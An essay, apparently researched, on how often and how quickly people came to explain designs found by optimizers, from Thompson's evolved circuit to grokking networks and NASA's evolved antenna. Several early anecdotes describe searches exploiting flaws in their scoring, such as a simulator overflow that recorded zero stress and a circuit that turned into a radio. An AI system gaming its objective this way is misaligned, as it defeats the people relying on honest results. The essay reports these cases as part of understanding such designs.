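# How Often Optimizer-Discovered Designs Were Later Explained, and How Long It Took

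## What counts as an explanation and how its delay is measured

An optimizer is a procedure that searches many candidate designs and keeps those that score best on a stated objective. Engineers and scientists use optimizers to design circuits, antennas, load-bearing structures and proteins, to choose moves in games, and to write programs and proofs. They set the objective and the range of candidates, and the optimizer finds the design. Some designs surprised the people who ran the search because the designs worked but nobody could say how. People have since explained some of these designs, but not all.

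Measuring how often optimizer-discovered designs were later explained, and how long that took, requires first defining what counts as an explanation and when the delay begins and ends.

### How a design can arrive without a reason

In evolutionary search, a program copies candidate designs, changes the copies at random and scores each one using an objective called a fitness function. The best scorers become the parents of the next round. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a walking robot scored on the distance it covers before it falls. The program keeps changes that raise the score without needing to work out why they do, so the researcher ends up with a design, a score and perhaps a long list of ancestors, but no explanation of why the design works.

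In gradient-based shape optimization, software divides a block of material into small cells. It simulates the block under load, calculates how the score would change if each cell held slightly more or less material, shifts material accordingly, and repeats. Each shift has a local reason, for example that more material in one cell makes the structure stiffer. But the engineer receives only a map of where the material should go, and cannot tell from it whether the pattern follows from a general rule.

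In self-play, a program plays a game against itself many times and adjusts the numerical weights of a neural network to make moves that led to wins more likely. The trained program returns a move and an estimate of the chance of winning, but not the plan behind the move, which a grandmaster would want. If there is a plan, it is somewhere in the weights.

Program and proof search generates candidate programs or proofs and passes each to a checker. A proof that passes may not explain its result, even though a proof is by definition a chain of reasons. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) points out that checking every line of a proof can convince a mathematician that a theorem is true and still leave the reason for it unclear. A proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, can also pass without anyone having read it.

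### Four grades, and a way of failing to earn one

People can understand more or less of why a design works, so the table uses four grades of explanation, each with one test, instead of a yes-or-no answer. It has a separate outcome for results that seemed surprising but turned out not to be when examined.

| Outcome | What people know | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Verified (grade 1) | That the design works, by trial or proof, but not why | Does it work outside the optimizer's own scoring, in a physical trial, a replication or a checked proof? |
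| Mechanism traced (grade 2) | Which parts matter and what each does | Can someone predict what altering a named part will do, and does a trial agree? |
| Principle found (grade 3) | A general rule behind the design | Can someone derive the design, or one as good, from the rule without running the optimizer? |
| Absorbed (grade 4) | An idea that people teach and use | Do people who had no part in the discovery make new designs with it, without the optimizer? |
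| Explained away | That the surprise came from a bug, an accident or a flaw in the objective | Does the advantage vanish once someone repairs the flaw? |

In 1997 Robert Feldt applied evolutionary search to the software that brakes aircraft as they land on a carrier, and got nearly perfect scores almost at once. Lehman and colleagues recount that enormous forces had overflowed the simulator's number format and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot. That design never reached even "verified". A lens system from another search is harder to classify. It met the formal specification and outperformed by a factor of two the designs that earlier work had identified as probably optimal, but one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick. Adding a limit on thickness removes the surprise, so this case belongs with those explained away. Both results were explained,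 but counting them with the rest would make people look better at understanding good designs than they are.

When investigators explain only some of a design's working parts, as happened with Adrian Thompson's evolved tone discriminator, the whole design stays at "verified".

The grades usually come in order, but they don't have to. Chess players can successfully copy a machine's idea before anyone has stated the rule behind it. Wide use alone does not qualify a design for a grade above "verified". Heidari and Mohseni note, for example, that doctors relied on general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of its mechanism.

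### Comparison with criteria for scientific understanding

Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) argue in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* that scientists would still want understanding even if they had an oracle whose predictions were always right. They draw their account of understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. On this account, scientists can understand a phenomenon if there is an intelligible theory of it. A theory is intelligible to them, in a given context, if they can "recognise qualitatively characteristic consequences" of it "without performing exact calculations". For example, a physicist meets this criterion if they can tell roughly what a sealed gas will do when heated, before writing down an equation.

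By Krenn and colleagues' criterion, even if a search found the best energy-storage material yet known, this would not count as understanding if chemists could not use the underlying principles in other contexts without computation. That criterion is close to the test for "principle found" and considerably stricter than the one for "mechanism traced", since someone can know what every part of a circuit does and be no better at designing the next one.

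De Regt's fuller 2017 criterion, quoted in *Technological Understanding* (de Jong and De Haro, 2025), also requires an explanation to fit the evidence and be internally consistent. Krenn and colleagues leave this requirement out of their summary, and they set aside whether a machine's explanation is true. Omitting the requirement would seriously weaken a history of odd-looking designs, because people readily tell plausible stories about them. The test for "mechanism traced" therefore requires a prediction that a trial could contradict.

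De Jong and De Haro extend the idea from theories to artefacts. For them, an artefact is intelligible to someone who can foresee the characteristic results of operating it without doing so. Their example is a radiologist who knows how a change of settings will alter an MRI scan. This standard is weaker than "mechanism traced", since the radiologist need not know what each magnet coil is for. They also hold that successful design always demonstrates technological understanding. That is plausible for human designers, who have to choose a physical effect and devise a structure that produces it. It fails for optimizers, which can produce a working structure without anyone having done either.

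On both accounts, whether an explanation is intelligible depends on the community, since what is clear to a specialist may be opaque to everyone else. The grades also depend on the community. A mechanism counts as traced once one competent group has published and checked it, while absorption by definition involves people outside that group.

Krenn and colleagues propose a test of understanding for machines as well. A teacher, human or artificial, explains a theory to a student, and a referee then questions the two separately. If the referee cannot distinguish the quality of their explanations, the teacher has understood the theory. A machine that passed this test might greatly shorten the delay, but the grades concern only what people know, so the delay would end only when the student had learned something.

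### A worked example: the sign function in four instructions

The sign function returns −1 if a whole number x is negative, 0 if it is zero and 1 if it is positive. Massalin reported in *Superoptimizer* (1987) that a standard compiler turned this function into nine instructions for the Motorola 68020 processor. Programmers working by hand typically needed eight, and clever ones could do it in six. The obvious method compares x with zero and jumps to a different place in the program depending on the result. Massalin's superoptimizer produced a version with four instructions and no comparisons or jumps.

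The superoptimizer looks for the shortest program that computes a given function. It generates every possible program of one instruction, then of two, and so on, and stops at the first that matches the original function. A full logical comparison could check only about 40 candidates a second, so Massalin ran each candidate on a few test inputs instead, which raised the rate to 50,000. For the sign function, the inputs began with −1000, 0 and 456 and continued through every whole number from −1024 to 1024. As Cox notes in a 2008 post also called *Superoptimizer*, a program can pass such tests and still be wrong, so a person has to check the ones that pass. Massalin inspected the results by hand and had yet to find an incorrect one.

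A register is a slot inside the processor that holds 32 binary digits. The program uses the register d0, which starts with the value x, and the register d1, which may start with any value. The carry flag is one extra digit. An addition sets it to 1 when the result needs more than 32 digits, and a subtraction sets it to 1 when it has to borrow. The leading digit of a negative number is always 1.

| Instruction | Effect | x = −5 | x = 0 | x = 5 |
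|---|---|---|---|---|
| add d0, d0 | Doubles d0; the leading digit moves into the carry | d0 = −10, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = 10, carry 0 |
| subx d1, d1 | Puts d1 − d1 − carry into d1 | d1 = −1, carry 1 | d1 = 0, carry 0 | d1 = 0, carry 0 |
| negx d0 | Puts 0 − d0 − carry into d0 | d0 = 9, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = −10, carry 1 |
| addx d1, d1 | Puts d1 + d1 + carry into d1 | d1 = −1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = 1 |

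If the input is −5, doubling it pushes the leading 1 into the carry. Subtracting both d1 and the carry from d1 then leaves −1, whatever d1 held before. The next instruction negates d0 only to set the carry, since nothing reads the value it leaves there. Subtracting a nonzero number from zero forces a borrow, so the carry becomes 1, and the last step gives −1 − 1 + 1 = −1. If the input is 5, the doubling leaves the carry at 0 and d1 becomes 0, but negating d0 sets the carry to 1, so the last step gives 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. If the input is 0, the carry stays at 0 throughout and the answer is 0.

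One input, −2³¹, is trickier. It is the most negative number a register can hold, and doubling it leaves 0 in d0. Under the simpler explanation, in which negx sets the carry only when d0 is nonzero, the carry would now be 0 and the program would return −2. It returns −1 because subx has left the carry at 1 and negx subtracts that too, which forces a borrow. The test inputs that Massalin lists are all far from −2³¹, so someone who had only those tests and the simpler explanation would have trusted a correct program for a slightly wrong reason.

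Massalin explained how the program uses the carry flag in the same paper that announced the program, so the design reached "mechanism traced" with a delay of zero. The design also rests on a principle, which is that the sign of x is s − 2n, where n is 1 if x is negative and 0 otherwise, and s is 1 if x is nonzero and 0 otherwise. The opening pair of instructions computes −n, negx puts s in the carry, and addx doubles −n and adds s. Massalin does not write this formula down, but identifies the opening pair as an idiom for extracting a sign and notes that it appears again in the program for absolute value. The paper also gives a version for the Intel 8086 processor that needs only three instructions, because a single 8086 instruction replaces the opening pair. Anyone who has the formula and knows the 8086 can write that version by hand, which is arguably enough for "principle found", again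 with no delay.

Absorption is harder to establish. *2-7. Sign Function*, from the programmers' handbook Hacker's Delight, teaches a four-instruction sign function, but it credits another source and relies on a shift instruction that Massalin's program does not use. Cox prints the 8086 version as an example of what a superoptimizer can find. Programmers clearly learned to compute signs in a few instructions, but nothing here shows that they learned it from this search, so the grade stays at "principle found".

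### Starting and stopping the clock

The explanation delay is the time from the first public report of a design to the first account that reaches a given grade. It starts with the report rather than the end of the search because outsiders seldom know when the search ended and could not have begun work on the design before it was reported. Each grade has its own delay. A circuit might reach "mechanism traced" in two years and "principle found" in fifteen, so readers could not tell which delay a single figure for "time to explanation" referred to.

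Massalin's delay of zero shows a weakness of the measure. Discoverers often analyze a design before they publish it, and the time this takes doesn't appear in the public record. A delay of zero means only that the explanation was published with the design. Long delays are also ambiguous, because a design may have gone unexplained for twenty years and then taken a month to explain once someone tried.

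A censored case is a design that nobody has explained by the time of the count, so only a minimum delay is known. It may still be explained later. Leaving such cases out makes explanation look faster than it was. For example, suppose ten designs were reported in 2016, and by 2026 six had been explained, after two years on average. The other four have already waited ten years each, so the average delay for all ten is at least (6 × 2 + 4 × 10) / 10 = 5.2 years, and it could be far higher. Including recent designs, however, can make the share explained look too low, because a month without an explanation is little evidence of whether one will come.

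Checking that a design works does not always show why it works. For a program of four instructions it nearly does, since the hand inspection that confirmed the program also showed how it operated, but larger designs can be verified without being explained. Heidari and Mohseni call a finding verified when someone has checked it by methods the community accepts, and understood only when members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) follows a proof through five stages, from generation to the textbooks, and sees a real possibility that mathematicians will soon face a verified proof of a major result that nobody can explain. A persuasive account of how a design works, in turn, is no evidence that it does. Heidari and Mohseni want every paper that reports an AI-found result to state whether any human can explain why it holds. If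 journals adopted this rule, anyone measuring delays would know a design's grade when the delay began. For older designs, researchers have to reconstruct the grade from what the discoverers published.

Different kinds of evidence on delays bear on different grades of explanation. Taking apart a circuit or a trained network can show what its components do, which is evidence of a traced mechanism but often of nothing more. Engineers who compare an optimized antenna or truss with theory learn whether a known rule would have produced it, and biochemists apply such a rule when they use what they learned from one protein to build a better one. Experiments that teach grandmasters a machine's ideas, and records of the moves that human players later adopted, bear on absorption, although a player can imitate well and understand little. Only counts over whole collections can yield a rate, and these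 are open to selection effects because the recorded cases may not be a fair sample of all cases. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and call the result a "greatest hits" collection, so it can show what sorts of things happen but not how often.

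## Evolved circuits and trained networks taken apart

Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit in the mid-1990s and investigated how it worked by disabling parts of it and watching what changed. One piece of the explanation is still missing three decades later.

### Thompson's tone discriminator

The circuit's one input carried a square wave, a voltage that jumps between low and high, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz. Its one output had to be 5 volts for one of these tones and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally measure the tone's period against a clock, or against the known time that a capacitor takes to charge through a resistor. As Thompson explained in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), this circuit had neither. It had only 100 logic cells in a 10 by 10 corner of a Xilinx XC6216, a chip that a computer can rewire by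 writing to its memory. The periods it had to tell apart were about a hundred thousand times longer than the few nanoseconds a signal takes to cross a cell, and many people thought the task was impossible.

A string of 1,800 bits determined what each cell computed and where it took its inputs from. The search started with 50 random strings, loaded each onto the real chip and played it ten half-second bursts of the two tones. The score depended on the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones, so it rewarded small improvements. Earlier attempts, which checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between 0 and 1, had failed.

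In the first generation, the best circuit put out 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one was mostly copying its input to its output. The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, and Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one. The run lasted two to three weeks. Thompson wrote that waveforms seen on the oscilloscope along the way "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". A logic gate is physically a small group of transistors that amplifies strongly. Designers make it behave digitally by giving it time to settle between changes, but the search did not enforce that rule.

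To find out which cells mattered, Thompson had a program pick cells at random and clamp their outputs at a constant 0 or 1. If the circuit still worked as well, the program left the clamp in place. Only 32 cells mattered, and a few of these had no connection through which they could affect the circuit's output. Thompson suspected that they acted through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

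When Thompson warmed the chip with a 60-watt bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows, the frequencies at which the circuit's output switched moved up or down. The circuit's score fell by about 7% on a different region of the same chip. The timing evidently relied on physical properties of the silicon, but these tests could not show which ones.

### The dissection of 1999

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell published a much closer analysis in 1999. Gordon and Bentley write in *On Evolvable Hardware* that the work took months. Thompson and Layzell first assumed that every cell was an ordinary logic gate, which gave them a logic diagram with three parts. Parts A and B contain feedback loops that could keep a signal circulating. But a 0 on one input of an AND gate holds its output at 0 regardless of the other input, and a high voltage at the circuit's input sets off a cascade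 of such effects that freezes every gate in A and B within 20 nanoseconds. The loop in part C that drives the output also settles.

The output changed only when the input fell from high to low. So Thompson and Layzell tried single high pulses, which the circuit had never received during the search, and it classified them correctly. Less than 200 nanoseconds after the pulse ended, the output went high if the pulse had lasted 50 microseconds (half a cycle at 10 kHz) and low if it had lasted 500 microseconds (half a cycle at 1 kHz). How long the input stayed low made no difference.

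The gates froze at the start of the pulse, yet what they did at the end depended on how long they had been frozen. This was hard to believe, so Thompson and Layzell looked for activity that the logic diagram had missed. Power consumption fell to its idle level during the pulse. They also routed internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time. This sometimes broke the circuit, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit was working, and none of these signals changed during the pulse. In case some signals were too brief to see from outside, they built a detector from two cells on the chip, but it detected none.

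A digital simulation of the circuit never distinguished the tones, even with many different delays and stray capacitances. A copy built from separate chips also failed. The original chip had some property, missing from both the simulation and the copy, that stored the length of the pulse.

Thompson and Layzell then went back through the evolutionary run to the first circuit that had responded to frequency. After each pulse, it oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams, and the mutations between them had changed only details such as the source of an input that a cell did not use. They found similar oscillations in part A of the final circuit just after each pulse.

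They could then explain most of the design. A pulse leaves part A in a starting state that depends on the pulse's length, so A oscillates differently for about 100 nanoseconds after pulses of different lengths. Parts B and C turn that difference into a steady output, and they reproduced what B and C do in simulation. The grey cells lay on or beside the paths from A to the other two parts, where timing is critical. Changing the delays on those paths in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the grey cells.

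They could not explain how the length of a pulse sets A's starting state while nothing is happening. They ruled out hidden signals, self-heating and metastability, in which a gate hovers between 0 and 1. They guessed that charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere in the chip's structure, through an unintended capacitance. The partial account was still useful because it showed that every high half-cycle resets the whole circuit to the same logic state. The circuit is therefore very unlikely to drift into a fault after hours of running, which the half-second tests could not have established.

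### Thirty years without the last piece

Nobody seems to have fully explained the circuit. It is a censored case with a delay of at least thirty years, counting from 1996, but nobody did serious work on it for most of that time.

One reason is that Xilinx discontinued the chip's XC6200 series shortly after Thompson's experiments, according to Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*. Xilinx had documented what every configuration bit did, but manufacturers later kept such formats secret and encrypted them. Whitley and colleagues could resume this work only because outsiders had reverse-engineered the format of a newer chip, the Lattice iCE40. They evolved a pulse generator on one iCE40 and loaded it onto three others of the same model. It produced no output on two of them and ran at a completely different frequency on the third.

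Other groups have repeated the task. In 2004, Langeheine, Trefzer and colleagues used an array of programmable transistors and tones of 40 and 200 kHz (*On the Evolution of Analog Electronic Circuits Using Building Blocks*). Their best circuits distinguished the tones less cleanly than Thompson's, and they measured the circuits' response across frequencies but did not trace a mechanism. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports a tone discriminator evolved on the iCE40, using a set-up that tested circuits over 130 times faster than previous set-ups. Because these are new circuits on different silicon, even a complete account of one would not explain what happens in Thompson's chip during a pulse.

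### The radio and the oscillators

Layzell also built a test platform, the evolvable motherboard, into which researchers plug components of their choice. One motive, given in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (Layzell, 1998), was that chips like Thompson's are hard to analyze because test equipment can reach only a small region of them. Evolution on the board soon produced a circuit that became almost as famous as the tone discriminator.

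Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002) describes an attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator from ten transistors and no capacitors. Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so Layzell also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise. Some circuits did not oscillate stably but amplified radio waves from nearby computers, and these signals stayed steady enough during the 2-millisecond measurement to score well. The circuit board's copper tracks served as an aerial, and an open switch provided the extremely high input resistance that such a receiver needs. In many of these circuits, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close, which was independent evidence of that resistance. In Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Layzell recalled reacting with "a mixture of respect and humor".

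The radio counts as explained, but ten of the 20 runs in the same experiment produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency, and Bird and Layzell could not work out exactly how these operated. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected did not oscillate. The programmable switches are almost certainly involved, but a probe can reach only their input and output connections. Some of the oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

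People remember this experiment for the radio, which has been explained, while the working oscillators were verified but never explained. Anyone who used well-known stories to estimate how often evolved circuits are explained would count the radio and miss the oscillators.

### Designs in familiar terms

Engineers could explain a design much faster when the search used parts and rules they already understood. In the 1990s John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford, and colleagues evolved programs that assemble analog circuits from standard components, and scored the results in a circuit simulator. A search for a low-pass filter, which lets low frequencies through and blocks high ones, produced a ladder with inductors along the signal path and capacitors leading off to ground. The inductors impede high frequencies and the capacitors divert them to ground, so each rung removes more of them.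 George Campbell had patented this arrangement in 1917. Filter theory already covered it, so the design reached "principle found" as soon as someone recognized it.

Koza's method partly explains this. Layzell remarked that it favours circuits that resemble conventional designs. It also scored every candidate in a simulator, so no circuit could rely, as Thompson's did, on physics that the simulator left out.

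Thompson and Layzell later evolved a tone discriminator that was easier to study, reported in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000). This time the circuits could use or ignore a 6 MHz clock, and had to work under a range of conditions. According to Gordon and Bentley, the winning circuit used the clock, and a digital simulation of it behaved exactly like the physical circuit. A simulation lets an analyst watch every signal without disturbing the circuit, though it does not by itself explain how the circuit works. The circuit was still strange, with many transient signals that led Thompson to suggest that a search can obey digital rules and still find designs people would not consider.

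Complete access does not always make a design easy to understand. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black or white, that all update at once by the same rule. In *A Genetic Algorithm Discovers Particle-Based Computation in Cellular Automata* (1994), Das, Mitchell and Crutchfield evolved rules for a majority task. The whole row should turn black if most cells start black, and white if most start white, although each cell's update depends only on its own colour and those of the three neighbours on either side. Each rule is a table of 128 entries that anyone can read, but the table does not show how the row as a whole settles on a colour.

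The three of them found the strategy by filtering out the regular regions of the pattern and treating the remaining borders as particles that travel and collide. Black and white regions form first. One kind of border between them stays still. At the other kind, a chequered patch grows into both regions at the same speed, so the smaller region disappears first. The collision that ends it creates a new border, and the surviving colour spreads behind that border over the chequered patch. They published this explanation with the design. In 1996 Hordijk, Crutchfield and Mitchell tested it with a model that contained only particles and their collisions, and the model's predictions of how often a rule would answer correctly were close to the measured rates. On the strictest reading of "mechanism traced", which requires such a test, the explanation took two years.

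### Networks trained on modular addition

Trained neural networks pose a similar problem, because every weight is recorded but the weights alone don't explain how the network works. One of the most closely studied small tasks is modular addition, which works like a clock face. On a clock with seven hours, for example, 5 + 4 = 2. In January 2022 Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported that small networks trained on such sums first memorized their examples. Much later, and rather suddenly, the networks began to get unseen sums right, but it was unclear what they had learned.

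Nanda, Chan and colleagues answered this for one network in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Their network added numbers modulo 113. It represented each number as an angle, so that, as *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) sums it up, addition became rotation. Write p for the modulus and w for a whole number called the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle. To add a and b, the network in effect gives each possible answer c the score

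cos(2πw(a + b − c)/p),

which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct answer. At a single frequency the best wrong answer scores 0.998, which is uncomfortably close. The network therefore added up scores at five frequencies, and a wrong answer that does well at one of them does badly at others. When Nanda and colleagues removed the components at these frequencies, performance collapsed, and when they removed the rest it did not suffer. That is enough for "mechanism traced", about a year after the first report.

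A general rule followed almost at once. Also in early 2023, Andrey Gromov published a formula for the weights of a two-layer network that does modular addition with no training at all. The hidden units in that network square their input. Most networks use units that replace negative values with zero, and for these *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) gives a proof. Each hidden unit computes

cos(2πwa/p + φ₁) + cos(2πwb/p + φ₂),

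where φ₁ and φ₂ are random angles. It replaces the sum with zero if it is negative, and multiplies the result by cos(2πwc/p + φ₁ + φ₂) to get its contribution to answer c. Averaged over the random angles, the contribution works out as 4/(3π²) times the score above, because the other terms cancel. With enough units the average settles down, and the probability that the correct answer wins tends to 1.

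Zhong, Liu and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), found networks that add differently, by averaging the two points on the circle. The direction of the average depends on a + b, so it carries the information needed. But its distance from the centre is |cos(πw(a − b)/p)|, which shrinks towards zero when the two points are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. At any one frequency, these networks therefore give a weaker signal for some pairs than for others, and they need the other frequencies to compensate. In the network that Nanda and colleagues described, the strength of the signal does not depend on a − b, so analysts can tell the two methods apart by measuring whether it does. Fairly small changes to the architecture determine which method a network learns. The explanation by Nanda and colleagues was right about the network they described, but it does not apply to every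 network with the same skill.

Researchers still disagree about how much the difference matters. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued in 2025 that the apparently different solutions are versions of one abstract algorithm, which they relate to the Chinese remainder theorem. If so, the network has one explanation or two depending on how abstractly someone describes it.

The question of why training arrives at these angles concerns the optimizer more than the design. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) calls a precise theory of this an open problem and notes that similar features appear in large language models when they do arithmetic. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* proposes that each unit's random starting weights determine which frequency it settles on. By 2026 the basic mechanism was familiar enough for others to use as a reference. *Assign and Add* (2026)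 compares a unit in a network trained on a more complicated arithmetic task with the pattern that Gromov's formula predicts for frequency 11, and finds a near-perfect match.

### Rival accounts of group multiplication

Modular addition is an example of a mathematical group. Another is the set of 120 ways to reorder five objects, where "multiplying" two reorderings means carrying out one after the other. In February 2023 Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that networks handle such groups with a generalization of the rotation method. The network represents each reordering as a matrix, multiplies the matrices, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. Their evidence came from patterns in the weights and outputs, and from tests in which they removed parts of the network.

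Ten months later, *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, by Stander, Yu and colleagues, described a different algorithm for the same task, one that doesn't require multiplying matrices. In their account, the units sort reorderings into classes called cosets. For example, sorting the 120 reorderings by where they send the fifth object gives five classes of 24. If the first reordering sends the fifth object to position 3, and the second sends whatever is in position 3 to position 1, then the combination sends the fifth object to position 1. That narrows the answer from 120 candidates to 24, and a few more facts of this kind identify it.

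Researchers found different algorithms in such similar networks partly because any function that depends only on the coset is a combination of entries from the matrices that Chughtai and colleagues were looking for. An analyst will find traces of those matrices in the weights whichever account is correct, so finding them doesn't show which one is.

In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues gave a fuller explanation that draws on both earlier ones. They then set a harder test by trying to turn each explanation into a proof of how accurate the network must be. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for only 45% of the networks they trained on the 120 reorderings, and they could derive no useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

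If the delay for group multiplication is measured to February 2023, it ends with an explanation that other researchers disputed within the year, even though it included experimental evidence. The networks are tiny and the mathematics is over a century old, so such disputes are presumably at least as common for larger designs. They may go unnoticed because few designs are analyzed by a second team.

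### From one artefact to a rule

Dissecting one design rarely yields a rule that covers others. Such a rule generally has to come from comparing several designs or from existing theory. Gordon and Bentley describe how Julian Miller and colleagues evolved many circuits that add one-bit and two-bit numbers, compared them by inspection, and worked out the principle of the ripple adder, which adds column by column and passes the carry along. Engineers already knew that principle, but the search had started without it. The group later evolved two-bit and three-bit multipliers that were much more compact than traditional ones, and used data mining to look for the principles behind them.

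Such success was not typical. Sekanina (2005), in *Evolutionary Approach to the Implementation Problem*, concluded that people generally do not understand how and why an evolved system performs its computation. Analysts of modular addition could draw on textbook trigonometry, so once Nanda and colleagues had identified the angles, they could work out a rule. There is no such shortcut for Thompson's circuit. If someone found an original chip and measured the missing capacitance, the circuit would reach "mechanism traced", but an engineer could do little with the result because the effect might be quite different on another chip from the same factory.

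## Antennas, structures and optical devices compared with theory

Thompson and Layzell got stuck because their simulation lacked some property of the chip. Engineers who optimize antennas, girders and optical devices seldom have this problem. Maxwell's equations describe how a bent wire radiates, the equations of elasticity describe how a steel plate bends, and software solves both well enough to predict how most prototypes will behave. But an engineer who can predict how a design will behave may still be unable to say why a wire bends where it does, or to reach an equally good design without running the search again.

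### NASA's evolved antenna

Space Technology 5 (ST5) was a NASA mission of three small satellites, each about half a metre across. Each antenna had to transmit at 8,470 MHz and receive at 7,209 MHz, weigh less than 165 grams and fit in a cylinder 15 cm high and 15 cm wide. The signal had to be circularly polarized, meaning that its electric field rotates as the wave travels. At every angle between 40° and 80° from the antenna's axis, the gain had to be at least 0 dBic, which is the gain of an ideal circularly polarized antenna that radiates equally in all directions. The antenna also had to reflect less than 1% of the transmitter's power back down the feed line.

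Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, used two evolutionary algorithms to design the antenna. Each algorithm designed one arm of bent wire, copied it three times and spaced the four arms a quarter turn apart around the axis.

One algorithm represented an arm as a small program, in which a "forward" command added a piece of wire and "rotate" commands set the direction of the next piece. Both the program and the arm could branch. The score multiplied three penalties, for reflected power, low gain and the number of directions in which the gain fell short. The algorithm scored each candidate several times, with small random errors in the angles and wire thickness, and kept the worst result, to favor designs that would tolerate small manufacturing errors. The other algorithm allowed no branches and represented an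 arm by the coordinates of its joints, which took 12 numbers for four segments.

The branching algorithm produced an antenna called ST5-3-10. It met the requirements in a test chamber, except that the measured reflected power was slightly too high, which the team attributed to the test equipment. The antenna's program did not help explain the design, since it used up to a dozen rotations in a row where two would have been enough.

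A contractor at New Mexico State University had meanwhile designed an antenna by hand, a quadrifilar helix with four wires wound around a common axis. Engineers know why that shape works. A phasing circuit normally feeds the wires a quarter of a cycle apart, which makes the field rotate. The evolved antenna needed no such circuit. The satellite carries one antenna on top and one underneath. Linden, Hornby and colleagues report that efficiency on a mock-up of the satellite was 38% with two helices, 80% with one antenna of each kind and 93% with two evolved antennas. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the contractor had aimed for a pattern that the mission's managers had listed as desirable, with its highest gain far from the axis.

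NASA was still testing ST5-3-10 for flight when the mission moved to a much lower orbit. The new orbit also required a gain of at least −5 dBic, about a third of the ideal antenna's strength, at every angle within 40° of the antenna's axis. No antenna with four identical arms fed together could meet this requirement. A wave travelling along the axis has an electric field that points sideways. A quarter turn of the antenna puts each arm where its neighbour was, so the field must stay the same. But a quarter turn changes the direction of any sideways field, so the field along the axis has to be zero. The 2003 measurements had already shown the gain dropping steeply within 20° of the axis. The team had accepted this because the mission did not then need coverage in those directions.

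So the team changed the search to single-arm antennas. They also ruled out branches, which had been hard to build accurately. Because the satellites would spin about 40 times a minute, the search rewarded even gain around the axis. The team had a new prototype within a month. The antenna flew on 22 March 2006, and *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* describes it as the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

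Symmetry explains why the first design could not do the new job, but it does not explain why the second design could. NASA's public page *Evolved Antenna* says that most human designers "would never think of such a design", but that is about finding the shape rather than explaining it. Engineers can calculate the current at every point of a wire and split it into characteristic modes, which are independent patterns of current that each resonate at their own frequency and radiate in their own way. An analyst could use this method to find out which modes the bent wire uses and which bends control them. Nobody seems to have published such an analysis of the ST5 antenna, so it stays at "verified". The delay is at least 23 years counting from the 2003 report, or a little less for the single-arm design that flew. As with Thompson's circuit, researchers did not spend all that time trying to explain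 the design. The antenna worked and the mission lasted only months, so NASA had no pressing need to know why it worked.

### Earlier crooked wires

Derek Linden, one of the ST5 designers, had already evolved similar wires as a doctoral student. Linden (1997), in *Automated Design and Optimization of Wire Antennas Using Genetic Algorithms*, joined seven straight wires end to end inside a cube half a wavelength on each side. The goal was to make circularly polarized gain as even as possible across the sky more than 10° above the horizon. The score was the sum of the squared differences from the average gain, and anything below about 800 was acceptable.

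The first seven-wire design, which scored about 330, had a computed gain that varied by less than 4 decibels across the sky, but the gain of the antenna Linden built varied by about 6. Linden attributed most of the difference to the metal sheet under the antenna, which was 1.2 metres square in the laboratory and infinite in the simulator. A simulation with the smaller sheet took over 24 hours instead of a few seconds, and its peaks and dips were in the same places as the measured ones. Thompson and Layzell had no such correction to make when their simulation disagreed with their circuit.

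Linden wrote that the search had created an antenna "with its own unique theory of operation". The thesis does not give that theory, but it contains some clues. Although the search considered only 1,600 MHz, the antenna worked well from 1,300 to 1,900 MHz. Linden inferred that it does not rely on resonance, in which a wire of the right length responds strongly at one frequency, and that its exact dimensions are therefore not critical.

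The good designs also looked nothing like each other. Two versions of the algorithm produced antennas that scored 223 and 185 but had quite different shapes, and Linden reported that no two designs had ever looked alike. Linden also scored about 360,000 random designs, whose average was far worse at 22,000, and improved the best 53 in small steps. About a quarter of these became acceptable antennas. Good designs are rare in this search space but scattered throughout it. If so, there may be no interesting reason why the wire in any one antenna bends where it does, and an explanation would have to describe what all the good antennas have in common.

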